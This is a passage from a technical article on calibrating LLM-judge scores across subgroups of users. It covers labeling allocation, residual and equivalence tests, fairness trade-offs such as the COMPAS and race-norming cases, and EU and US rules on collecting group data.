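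*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* warns that equal allocation can oversample small strata. Its strata are bands of the model's confidence, and its goal is to estimate overall accuracy, so labels beyond a small band's share of the data are mostly wasted. When the strata are groups of people whose results the evaluator intends to report, the evaluator oversamples the small groups on purpose.

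*Position* proposes a small pilot to estimate the standard deviations that error-based allocation needs, but these estimates can be badly wrong. If 80% of group B's outputs are good, a random sample of ten will all be good about one time in nine. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula gives B no more labels. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make error-based allocation less efficient than balanced allocation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* guards against this by keeping the estimated variance above zero and setting a minimum number of labels for each stratum.

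The evaluator also has to decide how much of the total budget to spend on labels. Landesberg and Narayan derive a rule for this:

labels / judge scores = √(cost of a score / cost of a label) × √(label variance / score variance)

The two variances measure how much a single label and a single score each contribute to the uncertainty. In the paper's experiment with 1,000 prompts, where a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as a judge score, the rule gives 17% as the share of prompts to label, compared with the 5% actually labeled. In the running example, if a label costs 100 times as much as a score, the rule gives about 12% of outputs for group A and 19% for group B. The share is higher in B because the judge is less informative there, which makes extra scores a worse substitute for labels.

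More elaborate designs select outputs individually instead of setting a number for each group. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the ideal version, in which an output's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance. But unequal chances within a group require unequal weights, and if the contributions are poorly predicted, these weights lower the group's ESS without any benefit. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organized by the judge's scores, and adding correction or adaptation only if it improves the result once the full cost of the evaluation is counted.

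## What subgroup diagnostics can and cannot detect

After collecting labels, an evaluator has to decide whether a group can use the shared correction. Several checks help, but each misses certain kinds of error. Small groups usually have so few labels that all the checks that depend on labels can also miss large errors.

### Overall agreement

Researchers usually check a judge by having people label a sample and measuring how well the judge agrees with them overall, not within each subgroup. If agreement is high, they analyze the judge's scores directly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice in simulations and released software called evalstats to replace it.

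Many of the simulations compare groups whose true averages are equal, so any significant difference is a false positive. Arawjo gave the simulated judge random noise and various biases, including shifts that affected only one group, and ran each of nine standard tests 200 times on each of 2,046 combinations of bias, noise and sample size. A sound test should find a difference in about 5% of runs. The false positive rate stayed close to 5% when Arawjo corrected the scores with PPI, but was far higher on raw judge scores. In one case with pass-or-fail verdicts, it was about 37% even though chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81.

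For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often describe as "almost perfect". This is probably because random noise lowers agreement but also makes bias harder for the test to detect. When a judge's ratings have little noise, even a small bias can produce a significant difference.

These false positives come from errors that differ between groups, and collecting more judge scores makes them more likely. Suppose a judge favors one group by 0.07 standard deviations, a moderate bias in the simulations. By the usual formula, a test on raw scores would show a false difference about 11% of the time with 200 scores per group and 35% of the time with 1,000.

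Arawjo also found a real case, in 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters gave essays on the four topics similar marks (p = 0.47). The average mark from six language-model judges differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges marked essays on one topic too high. With 30 human-marked essays per topic, agreement between judges and raters was 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial, but anyone who relied on that figure would have reported a false difference between topics. Arawjo then repeated the PPI-corrected analysis with 300 random samples of human marks, and it produced a false finding in 3.7% of them.

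### Whether the labels can support a check

A group check starts with the number of labels in each group and their effective sample size. The evalstats software does not report PPI statistics with fewer than 15 labels per group, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. These minimums are meant to keep the tests valid, but they don't guarantee informative results. In group B of the running example, the judge's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.46, so 15 labels would give an interval of plus or minus 23 points.

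The labeled outputs also have to be a random sample of the group's outputs. In Crayton, under the neutral prompt, 96% of the automatic scorer's flags were correct in a balanced sample, but only 67% in a sample that deliberately included many hard cases. An evaluator who labels mostly suspicious outputs in one group and ordinary ones in another could find a difference that comes entirely from the sampling.

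An evaluator can partly check for this without more labels, by comparing the judge's average score on the group's labeled outputs with its average on the rest:

z = (average on labeled outputs − average on the others) / standard error of the difference

z values beyond about 2 in either direction are suspicious. If the judge passes 70% of group B's 50 labeled outputs and 64% of its other outputs, z is about 0.9, which is unremarkable. This check can't detect selection on features that don't affect the judge's verdicts.

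The calibration set must also cover the scores the group receives. Landesberg and Narayan flag a system if more than 5% of its judge scores fall outside the range of scores in the calibration set. An evaluator can compute this share for each group. For instance, a chatbot's worst answers in Bengali might score lower than anything in a mostly English calibration set.

### The mean residual

The main check is what Landesberg and Narayan call the transport test. The evaluator applies the existing calibration to a group's labeled outputs and computes

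mean residual ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the residuals) / √n

where n is the number of labels, or the effective sample size if the labels have weights. If the interval excludes zero, the calibration is wrong on average for that group. As in the method's own estimates, the residuals should come from a calibration fitted without the outputs being tested.

In their Chatbot Arena experiment, Landesberg and Narayan fitted the calibration on one version of the AI system and tested it on the other four. It passed on three, including the larger model and the one with a modified prompt. It failed on the deliberately unhelpful version, where the mean residual was −0.31, so the calibrated scores overrated that version's answers by 31 points out of 100 on average. In the programming experiment, the test also detected a smaller error of 6.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged its own code.

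An error of 31 points is easy to detect, and these tests compared AI systems with GPT-5 as the reference, so they provide little evidence about whether the test would detect an error of 5 or 10 points in a group of people. Detection depends mostly on the number of labels, as this table shows for residuals with a standard deviation of 0.46. The last column gives the chance of detecting the 10.8-point error that shared PPI leaves in group B.

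| Labels | 95% interval | Error detected four times out of five | Chance of detecting B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 13 points | 18 points | 38% |
| 100 | ± 9 points | 13 points | 65% |
| 200 | ± 6 points | 9 points | 91% |
| 800 | ± 3 points | 5 points | over 99% |

With 50 labels, the low end of the recommended 50 to 200, the test would usually miss an error large enough to make group B's service look much worse than group A's.

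When a group fails the diagnostic, the evaluator could add the mean residual to the group's estimate. Landesberg and Narayan mention this option but prefer to recalibrate where possible, because adding the residual corrects only the average.

Subgroup diagnostics cannot detect an error that the judge shares with the human raters, however many labels are collected. If both mark down essays for dialect spellings, the residuals can average zero even though the writers are treated unfairly. When the subgroups consist of raters, the residuals have to be computed from each group's own ratings, not from majority labels.

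### Errors that cancel out

A group's mean residual can also be close to zero when the curve makes large errors in opposite directions. Suppose the judge passes 75% of the outputs in a third group, C. The shared curve from the running example gives passed outputs a 94.7% chance of being good and failed ones 36.5%, but in group C, 87% of the passed outputs and 60% of the failed ones are good. The curve is about 8 points too high for passed outputs and 23 points too low for failed ones. Because there are three times as many passes as fails, the errors nearly cancel and the estimated pass rate is almost exactly right.

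The group's average may be all the evaluator needs, but the scores will mislead anyone who uses them to make decisions about individual outputs. The average can also become inaccurate later. If a new version of the chatbot raises the share of passes to 90%, and the shares of good outputs among passes and among fails stay the same, the estimate for group C will be almost 5 points too high.

To detect these errors, the evaluator computes the mean residual separately in each band of scores:

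residual for group g in band b = average of (Y − f) over the labeled outputs of g whose score f falls in b

Even with a pass-or-fail judge, which has only two bands, about 12 of 50 labels from group C would fall on failed outputs. The interval for that band would be about plus or minus 27 points, so the 23-point error would usually go undetected.

Another way to find errors that cancel is to estimate the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J in each group. Fiedler proposes two checks, which are whether J is large enough for a stable correction and whether the difference in J is small compared with its uncertainty:

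ΔJ = J_B − J_A, with an interval from resampling the labels

These checks are especially relevant to shared Rogan-Gladen. When J is low, Fiedler often advises treating every estimate with more caution rather than simply switching estimators.

In the running example, J is 0.70 in group A and 0.55 in group B. With 450 labels in A and 50 in B, the difference of −0.15 has a standard error of 0.15, so a test would detect it only about one time in six. In Fiedler's simulations, a difference of only 0.05 made the intervals from shared Rogan-Gladen miss the true value too often, even with a moderately good judge. If both groups had 500 labels and error rates like group A's, the standard error of the difference would still be about 0.06.

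Fiedler describes an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration. Even a difference in J of exactly zero wouldn't be sufficient. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity 0.70 in one group, and 0.70 and 0.90 in another, so that J is 0.60 in both. If 80% of outputs are good in each group, the judge understates the first group's pass rate by 2 percentage points and the second's by 22. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

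### One figure for the worst group

With many groups and score bands, the evaluator may want a single number. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* uses the multicalibration error:

MCE = the largest value, over all groups g, of R_g / τ_g

R_g is the range of the group's running total of residuals in score order, divided by the number of outputs, n_g. The denominator,

τ_g = √(sum of f × (1 − f)) / n_g

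is the amount of noise to expect if the scores are perfectly calibrated. The running total detects errors that cancel in the group's average, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose score bands.

The figure measures the strength of the evidence for an error, not its size. For group B under the shared curve, the systematic part of R_g is about 7 points. Dividing by τ_g gives about 1.4 with 50 labels and 14 with 5,000, even though the error is the same. Perfectly calibrated scores produce a value of roughly 1.6 on average by chance, so 1.4 couldn't be distinguished from noise. A large group with a small error can therefore have the highest value even when a small group has a much larger error. The maximum also rises by chance as the evaluator adds groups, so its threshold needs to account for the number of groups. It's safer to report R_g and the number of labels for every group alongside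 the maximum.

### Two versions of the same text

All the checks so far compare different texts from different groups. An evaluator can also give the judge two versions of the same text that differ only in dialect, or two identical requests in which the user states a different age or nationality. The result is

average of (score of version 2 − score of version 1)

with an interval based on the variation in these differences. This doesn't require human labels, so the evaluator can afford many pairs. If 10% of verdicts change from pass to fail and 4% change the other way, 500 pairs give a difference of −6 points with an interval of about plus or minus 3.

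This test can show that the judge reacts to the feature itself if the two versions are equally good. As in the dialect and language studies, unnatural rewriting may affect the scores, and the judge can score consistently but incorrectly.

Even a perfect result on a test that varies only the group wouldn't justify a shared calibration. Users in group B may ask about different topics or get shorter answers, and the judge may handle those differently. The test excludes these differences, but they still affect the group's estimate. The test is most useful for finding out why a group's mean residual is large.

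### Testing many groups

An evaluator who tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when the calibration is right for every group. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Mehrotra and colleagues used it, as did Landesberg and Narayan, whose threshold for four systems was 0.0125.

The correction makes real errors harder to detect. For 20 groups the significance threshold is 0.0025, and the chance of detecting group B's 10.8-point error falls from 38% to about 9% with 50 labels and from 91% to 61% with 200. The stricter threshold is reasonable when a researcher wants to claim that a judge is biased. But if an evaluator shares a calibration across groups whenever the result is non-significant, the correction makes sharing more likely, and increasingly so as groups are added.

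In Crayton's data, for example, the scorer's false-positive rates varied widely across the six ways of prompting, but none of the 15 pairwise differences was significant after correction. Crayton calculates that detecting a difference between rates of about 20% and 30% takes 292 acceptable responses per prompt. In the running example, specificity is measured only on bad outputs, which make up 20% of the total, so the equivalent test would require about 1,460 labels in each group.

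The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than (its rank / m) × q, and flags the group with that p-value and all groups before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to q. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a q between 5% and 20% for comparisons of many systems. A high q suits a first screening of groups, where a false alarm only means collecting some extra labels.

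Checking combinations of characteristics makes the shortage of labels worse. Six languages, three age bands, two genders and four regions produce 144 combinations, so 500 labels would provide an average of three or four for each. But checking only one characteristic at a time can miss errors completely. Suppose young women and older men have a mean residual of +10 points, and young men and older women have −10. If the four groups are the same size, the mean residuals for women, men, younger people and older people are all zero. Partial pooling can help estimate the errors for many combinations, but it can't replace missing labels, so the evaluator should choose the most important combinations in advance and label enough outputs from each.

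As in the drug trials, picking the worst group after looking at the results exaggerates its error. With 20 groups, 50 labels in each and no real errors, the group with the most negative mean residual would appear to be 12 points off on average. To avoid this, the evaluator can collect new labels from that group and estimate the error from those alone. If that isn't possible, shrinkage removes some of the exaggeration.

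### Showing that an error is small

A test can miss a difference because there are too few labels. To justify sharing a calibration, an evaluator therefore has to decide how large an error is acceptable and show that the group's error is smaller than that.

Educational testing has a long-used convention. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), Williamson, Xi and Breyer set out the criteria that ETS used for essay scoring. One is the standardized difference between machine and human marks:

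(average machine mark − average human mark) / √((machine variance + human variance) / 2)

The standardized mean difference between human and machine marks should be no larger than 0.15 overall and 0.10 for any subgroup, in either direction. ETS's open-source evaluation software, RSMTool, has a variant of this measure for subgroups that first standardizes human and machine marks separately over the whole population. This variant measures only differences between groups, so a machine that is equally harsh on everyone passes.

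In the running example, the raw judge's standardized difference is just under 0.10 in size for group A and 0.36 for group B. The shared curve reduces group B's to 0.18, which is still above the 0.10 limit. For this group, that limit corresponds to about 4 percentage points in the pass rate. An examination board with thousands of human-marked essays can check for a difference that small, but with only 50 labels, a group for which the judge has no bias would exceed the limit about half the time by chance. Comparing the estimate with 0.10 is therefore not enough without accounting for the estimate's uncertainty.

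An equivalence test takes this uncertainty into account:

1. Before looking at the labels, choose a margin, which is the largest mean residual that wouldn't change any decision.
2. Compute a 90% interval for the group's mean residual, using 1.645 in place of 1.96.
3. Conclude that the error is acceptably small only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to reject an error above the margin and the other to reject an error below minus the margin. An evaluator who wants to share a calibration must now show that the group's error is within the margin. With too few labels, the interval is too wide to fit inside the margin, and the group can't pass the test.

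With residuals like group B's, 50 labels give a 90% interval of plus or minus 10.8 points, which is too wide for a 10-point margin even if the observed mean is zero. With 200 labels and no true error, the group would pass with a 10-point margin about 84% of the time, but never with a 5-point margin. It would need about 735 labels to have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. The range that Landesberg and Narayan recommend can therefore rule out very large errors, but not errors of 5 points.

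A group can also fail the ordinary test and pass the equivalence test. With 10,000 labels, a 1-point error would often be statistically significant, but the evaluator might reasonably ignore it.

### Choosing what to do with a group

The table gives one way to turn these results into a decision. "Interval" means the 90% interval for the group's mean residual under the shared calibration.

| Result | Decision |
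|---|---|
| The interval lies inside the margin, and the score bands and error rates show no clear problem | Share the calibration |
| The interval lies inside the margin, but there are clear errors in some score bands | Share it for the group's current average, but not for individual scores |
| The interval lies entirely outside the margin | Calibrate separately, and report the interval even if it is wide |
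| The interval crosses the edge of the margin | Collect more labels, or use constrained pooling if there was no earlier reason to expect this group to differ |
| J is close to zero | Ignore the judge and use the human labels alone, if there are enough |
| Fewer than 15 labels or an effective sample size below 15, or labels that aren't a random sample | Report no figure for the group |
| Many judge scores outside the calibrated range | Report no figure until there are labels in that range |

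A decision to share one calibration across subgroups applies only to the judge, prompt and population that the evaluator checked. Landesberg and Narayan recommend repeating the mean residual test on fresh labels, because the relationship between judge scores and human ratings can change over time.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example uses shared PPI and a margin of 5 points. On average, group A's interval would run from about −4 to +1.5 points, so the evaluator could keep the shared correction for that group. With 50 labels, group B's interval would run from about 0 to 22 points, which leaves the decision open. With 200 labels, it would run from 5.4 to 16.2 points, and the evaluator would calibrate group B separately.

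## Whether group membership should be used in calibration

To calibrate a group separately, the evaluator has to know who belongs to it, and some people object to any use of that information. The objection is much weaker when the evaluator is measuring a system than when the judge is scoring people. In the running example, correcting group B's pass rate from 64% to 80% changes only an estimate of how well the chatbot works, not anyone's score. But if a university adds marks to every essay by a second-language writer, a first-language writer and a second-language writer who hand in identical essays get different marks.

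Correcting people's scores by group can also be inaccurate. Suppose a judge takes ten marks off any essay with unidiomatic phrasing, and half of the second-language writers write that way. The group's scores are then five marks too low on average. Adding five marks to every essay in the group corrects the average, but half of the writers are still five marks short and the other half get five too many.

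### Adjusting job applicants' test scores

The United States used group-based scoring on a large scale in the 1980s. The US Employment Service, whose state offices refer job seekers to employers, had an aptitude test called the General Aptitude Test Battery. On average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below White applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. In 1980 the agency decided to convert each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group. *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (Gottfredson, 1994) gives an example from a set of skilled jobs, where a raw score of 300 became the 79th percentile for a Black applicant, the 62nd for a Hispanic applicant and the 38th for anyone else. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group.

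The Justice Department threatened to sue for reverse discrimination. In 1986 the two agencies agreed to stop expanding the system until a National Academy of Sciences panel had reviewed it. The panel reported in 1989. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of its report, explains the dispute using a study of 136 working carpenters who took the test and whose supervisors rated their work.

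| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers: passed / failed the test | 60 / 11 | 8 / 8 |
| Poor workers: passed / failed the test | 9 / 11 | 5 / 24 |
| Share of good workers who failed | 15% | 50% |
| Share of poor workers who passed | 45% | 17% |
| Share of those passing who were poor workers | 13% | 38% |

A good Black carpenter was about three times as likely to fail as a good White one, so the test looks unfair to Black workers. But a Black carpenter who passed was also about three times as likely to be a poor worker, which makes the same test look too generous to them. (With only 16 good Black carpenters, these percentages are rough. They also assume that the supervisors rated everyone fairly.)

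The panel gave more weight to good workers who failed the test. The test predicted job performance only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.3, so many capable people failed it, especially in groups with lower average scores. The panel calculated that a raw-score cutoff that referred 20% of White applicants to employers would refer only 4% of Black applicants. Scoring within groups would raise the 4% to 20% and lower the correlation with performance only from 0.22 to 0.20. The panel therefore recommended keeping some form of adjustment, but called it deceptive to give applicants percentiles without telling them that each group had its own scale.

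Gottfredson replied that the panel had presented a political choice as a scientific one. In her recalculation, an adjustment that passes six more of the good Black carpenters also passes 12 more of the poor performers. The share of Black carpenters whom the test classifies correctly falls from 71% to 58%, and most of those who pass are now poor performers. Every Black and Hispanic applicant receives the adjustment, and it mostly helps those who already score fairly high, although the argument for it is about capable people with low scores. For each person it moves up the list, someone with a higher raw score moves down.

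Congress ended within-group scoring with Section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, which forbids employers and referral agencies to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This wording also covers alternatives such as the bonus points that Sackett and Wilk (1994) discuss in *Within-Group Norming and Other Forms of Score Adjustment in Preemployment Testing*.

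Within-group scoring gives every group the same distribution of scores, whatever the human ratings are, while separate calibration makes each score predict the human rating as well as possible. The two can move a group's scores in opposite directions. The panel found that a single prediction formula slightly overestimated Black workers' ratings, if it erred at all, so separate calibration would have lowered their scores a little. Section 106 seems to forbid both methods, because it makes no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy. But it applies only to employment tests, and an evaluator who only measures a hiring tool's errors by group isn't altering scores.

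### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

The carpenters' test failed both standards of fairness, but even a well-calibrated score usually cannot meet both. Suppose a judge marks 100 essays by native speakers and 100 by second-language writers, and human examiners would pass 80 of the native speakers' essays and 60 of the second-language writers'.

| | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
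| Judge passes: good / bad essays | 72 / 8 | 36 / 4 |
| Judge fails: good / bad essays | 8 / 12 | 24 / 36 |
| Share of passed essays that are good | 90% | 90% |
| Share of failed essays that are good | 40% | 40% |
| Share of good essays that fail | 10% | 40% |
| Share of bad essays that pass | 40% | 10% |

The judge's verdicts are calibrated in both groups, because an essay that passes has a 90% chance of being good and one that fails has a 40% chance, whoever wrote it. But a good essay by a second-language writer is four times as likely to fail as one by a native speaker. If the judge's error rates for second-language writers matched its rates for native speakers, it would pass 54 good and 16 bad essays by second-language writers. Only 77% of those passing essays would be good, compared with 90% for native speakers.

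Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable unless the groups have equal true rates or the predictions are perfect. The proof is short. If scores are calibrated within group g, the group's average score equals its true rate θ_g. Suppose good essays have the same average score, y, in both groups, and bad essays have the same average score, x. Then in each group

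θ_g × y + (1 − θ_g) × x = θ_g, or (1 − θ_g) × x = θ_g × (1 − y)

When two groups have different values of θ_g, both equations can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, so the scores are never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal true rates or nearly perfect prediction.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the exact relationship:

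share of bad essays that pass = θ / (1 − θ) × (1 − V) / V × share of good essays that pass

where V is the share of passed essays that are good. If V is the same in two groups but θ isn't, at least one error rate has to differ. Chouldechova was studying COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups. Both were approximately right, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants.

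The result matters when a score determines what happens to a person, because someone then has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that in hiring, employers tend to care more about how likely a candidate who passes is to be good, while applicants may care more about how likely a good candidate is to pass.

The conflict doesn't matter for estimating a group's average, because calibration within a group always makes its average right, as the first step of the proof shows. For example, giving each passed essay a score of 0.9 and each failed one 0.4 produces averages of exactly 80% and 60%, although the two groups' error rates are very different. An evaluator who only wants to know how well a chatbot serves each group can therefore calibrate within groups and ignore the difference in error rates. In the running example,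 the theorem doesn't force the judge's sensitivity to be lower in group B, because both groups have a true pass rate of 80%.

### European rules on sensitive data

European Union data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Age and gender aren't on the list, but first language could count if it reveals ethnic origin. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems, such as software that marks students or screens job applicants, use special-category data to detect and correct bias.

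The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, deleted that paragraph and put the permission in a new Article 4a. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the provider must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical limits prevent other uses of the data, and strong security measures such as pseudonymization protect it.
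- Only authorized people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

The new article also extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. For them, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A company testing a health chatbot could probably rely on this. The article doesn't oblige such companies to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, whereas Article 4a already applies.

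According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies urged legislators in January to keep the words "strictly necessary", and the final text retains them.

These conditions affect the choice of method. Giving a judge two versions of the same text requires no personal data, so an evaluator who wants ethnic data has to explain why that test isn't enough, for instance because the groups ask about different things. The deletion rule makes audits harder to repeat, since the evaluator may have to collect the data again. Scoring people by group also seems hard to reconcile with deletion, because it requires every new person's membership for as long as the system runs. The penalized scoring rules that ETS researchers developed for essays are more compatible with deletion, because they need group membership only during fitting.

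### Missing and inferred group labels

Developers often don't know which groups their users belong to, and some use software to guess from names or writing style. Wrong guesses distort the measured gap. Suppose group B makes up 10% of users, and the software recognizes 80% of them but also assigns 5% of group A to group B. Only 64% of the people it places in B really belong there, while 2.3% of those it places in A actually belong to B. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to how well the chatbot serves each person, then

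measured gap = true gap × (0.64 − 0.023)

and a true gap of 10 points appears as about 6. An evaluator who learns the real groups of a random sample can estimate that multiplier and divide by it, much as Rogan-Gladen divides by J.

But guesses about group membership often depend on the same features that cause the judge's errors. Suppose the judge underrates half of group B by 20 points because of their phrasing and makes no errors for anyone else, so the group's true average error is 10 points. Software that recognizes members of B only by that phrasing will find just the affected half, and the measured average error will be 20 points. Something similar may have happened when GPT-4o marked American students' essays, since its extra error on non-native writers appeared only among those it recognized as non-native.

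Asking people directly is safer, and an evaluator who estimates group B's pass rate from human labels alone needs group membership only for the 500 labeled outputs, not for all 10,000. This estimate doesn't use the judge's scores on group B's other outputs, but in the running example those scores add little precision. People who decline to answer may still differ from those who reply.

The aptitude-test panel worried that applicants might claim minority status to get a better score. Users have no such reason to misreport their group in an audit that doesn't affect them.

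### Coarse categories, privacy and extra work

The Employment Service had three scoring tables, for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everybody else. Even within these groups, a single national adjustment didn't fit every job. Across 72 jobs, the middle half of the gaps between minority and majority workers' average scores ran from 0.65 to 1.10 standard deviations, while sampling error alone would have produced a range of 0.74 to 0.96. An evaluator measuring a system can split coarse categories where there are enough labels, or calibrate on measured features of the text. Someone scoring people has to put each person in a category, including people who fit none of them well.

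Collecting group data also creates a privacy risk, especially when the data is linked to what people asked a health chatbot. Asking only people in the labeled sample for their group reduces that risk, as does storing their answers separately from the conversations and deleting them after the audit. These steps don't eliminate the risk, and a detailed result for a very small group might still identify someone.

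Members of small groups also have to do more labeling per person. If only members of group B can label its outputs, and an evaluator collects 250 labels from each group, the average member of B supplies nine times as many labels as the average member of A. The work can also be unpleasant when the outputs are insults aimed at the group. Evaluators can pay the labelers and request fewer labels from B. With 150 labels from B and 350 from A, the ratio falls to about four, though the estimates for B become somewhat less precise.

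### Refusing to collect group data

Some people would rather not collect the data at all, because an organization can't leak or misuse information it doesn't have. Measuring gaps can also create pressure to change people's scores. Gottfredson reports that after the panel's endorsement, staff at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, threatened to sue several large companies unless they adjusted their tests by race.

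The US government now opposes much of this kind of measurement. It objects to "disparate impact" rules, under which a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended the harm. Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department argued that the EEOC's guidance on such cases was wrong because it was based only on outcomes, not intent. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old later that month. The law firm Seyfarth says that a separate EEOC proposal would end the government's most comprehensive source of demographic data on US workforces.

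The statute itself hasn't changed, and according to the National Law Review it applies to AI hiring tools as it does to any other selection procedure. The 1991 act that banned adjusting scores by group also wrote the disparate-impact rule into law, in section 105. Anyone who brings a disparate-impact claim must show that a practice affects groups differently, which is very hard without data on the groups. So Congress prohibited using race or sex to change a person's test result but kept a rule that depends on measuring results by race and sex.

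The argument about intent is also a poor fit for automated judges. A judge can underrate a dialect without anyone at the company intending it, so looking for intent would miss the problem. Calibration doesn't treat every difference in outcomes as unfair, because a real difference in quality leaves no residual if the labels are fair.

Withholding group membership doesn't make a judge neutral either. The scoring rule in Kleinberg and colleagues' model doesn't use group membership, but they point out that it can still be biased. In the running example, an evaluator without group data couldn't discover that the judge fails a quarter of the good outputs in group B.
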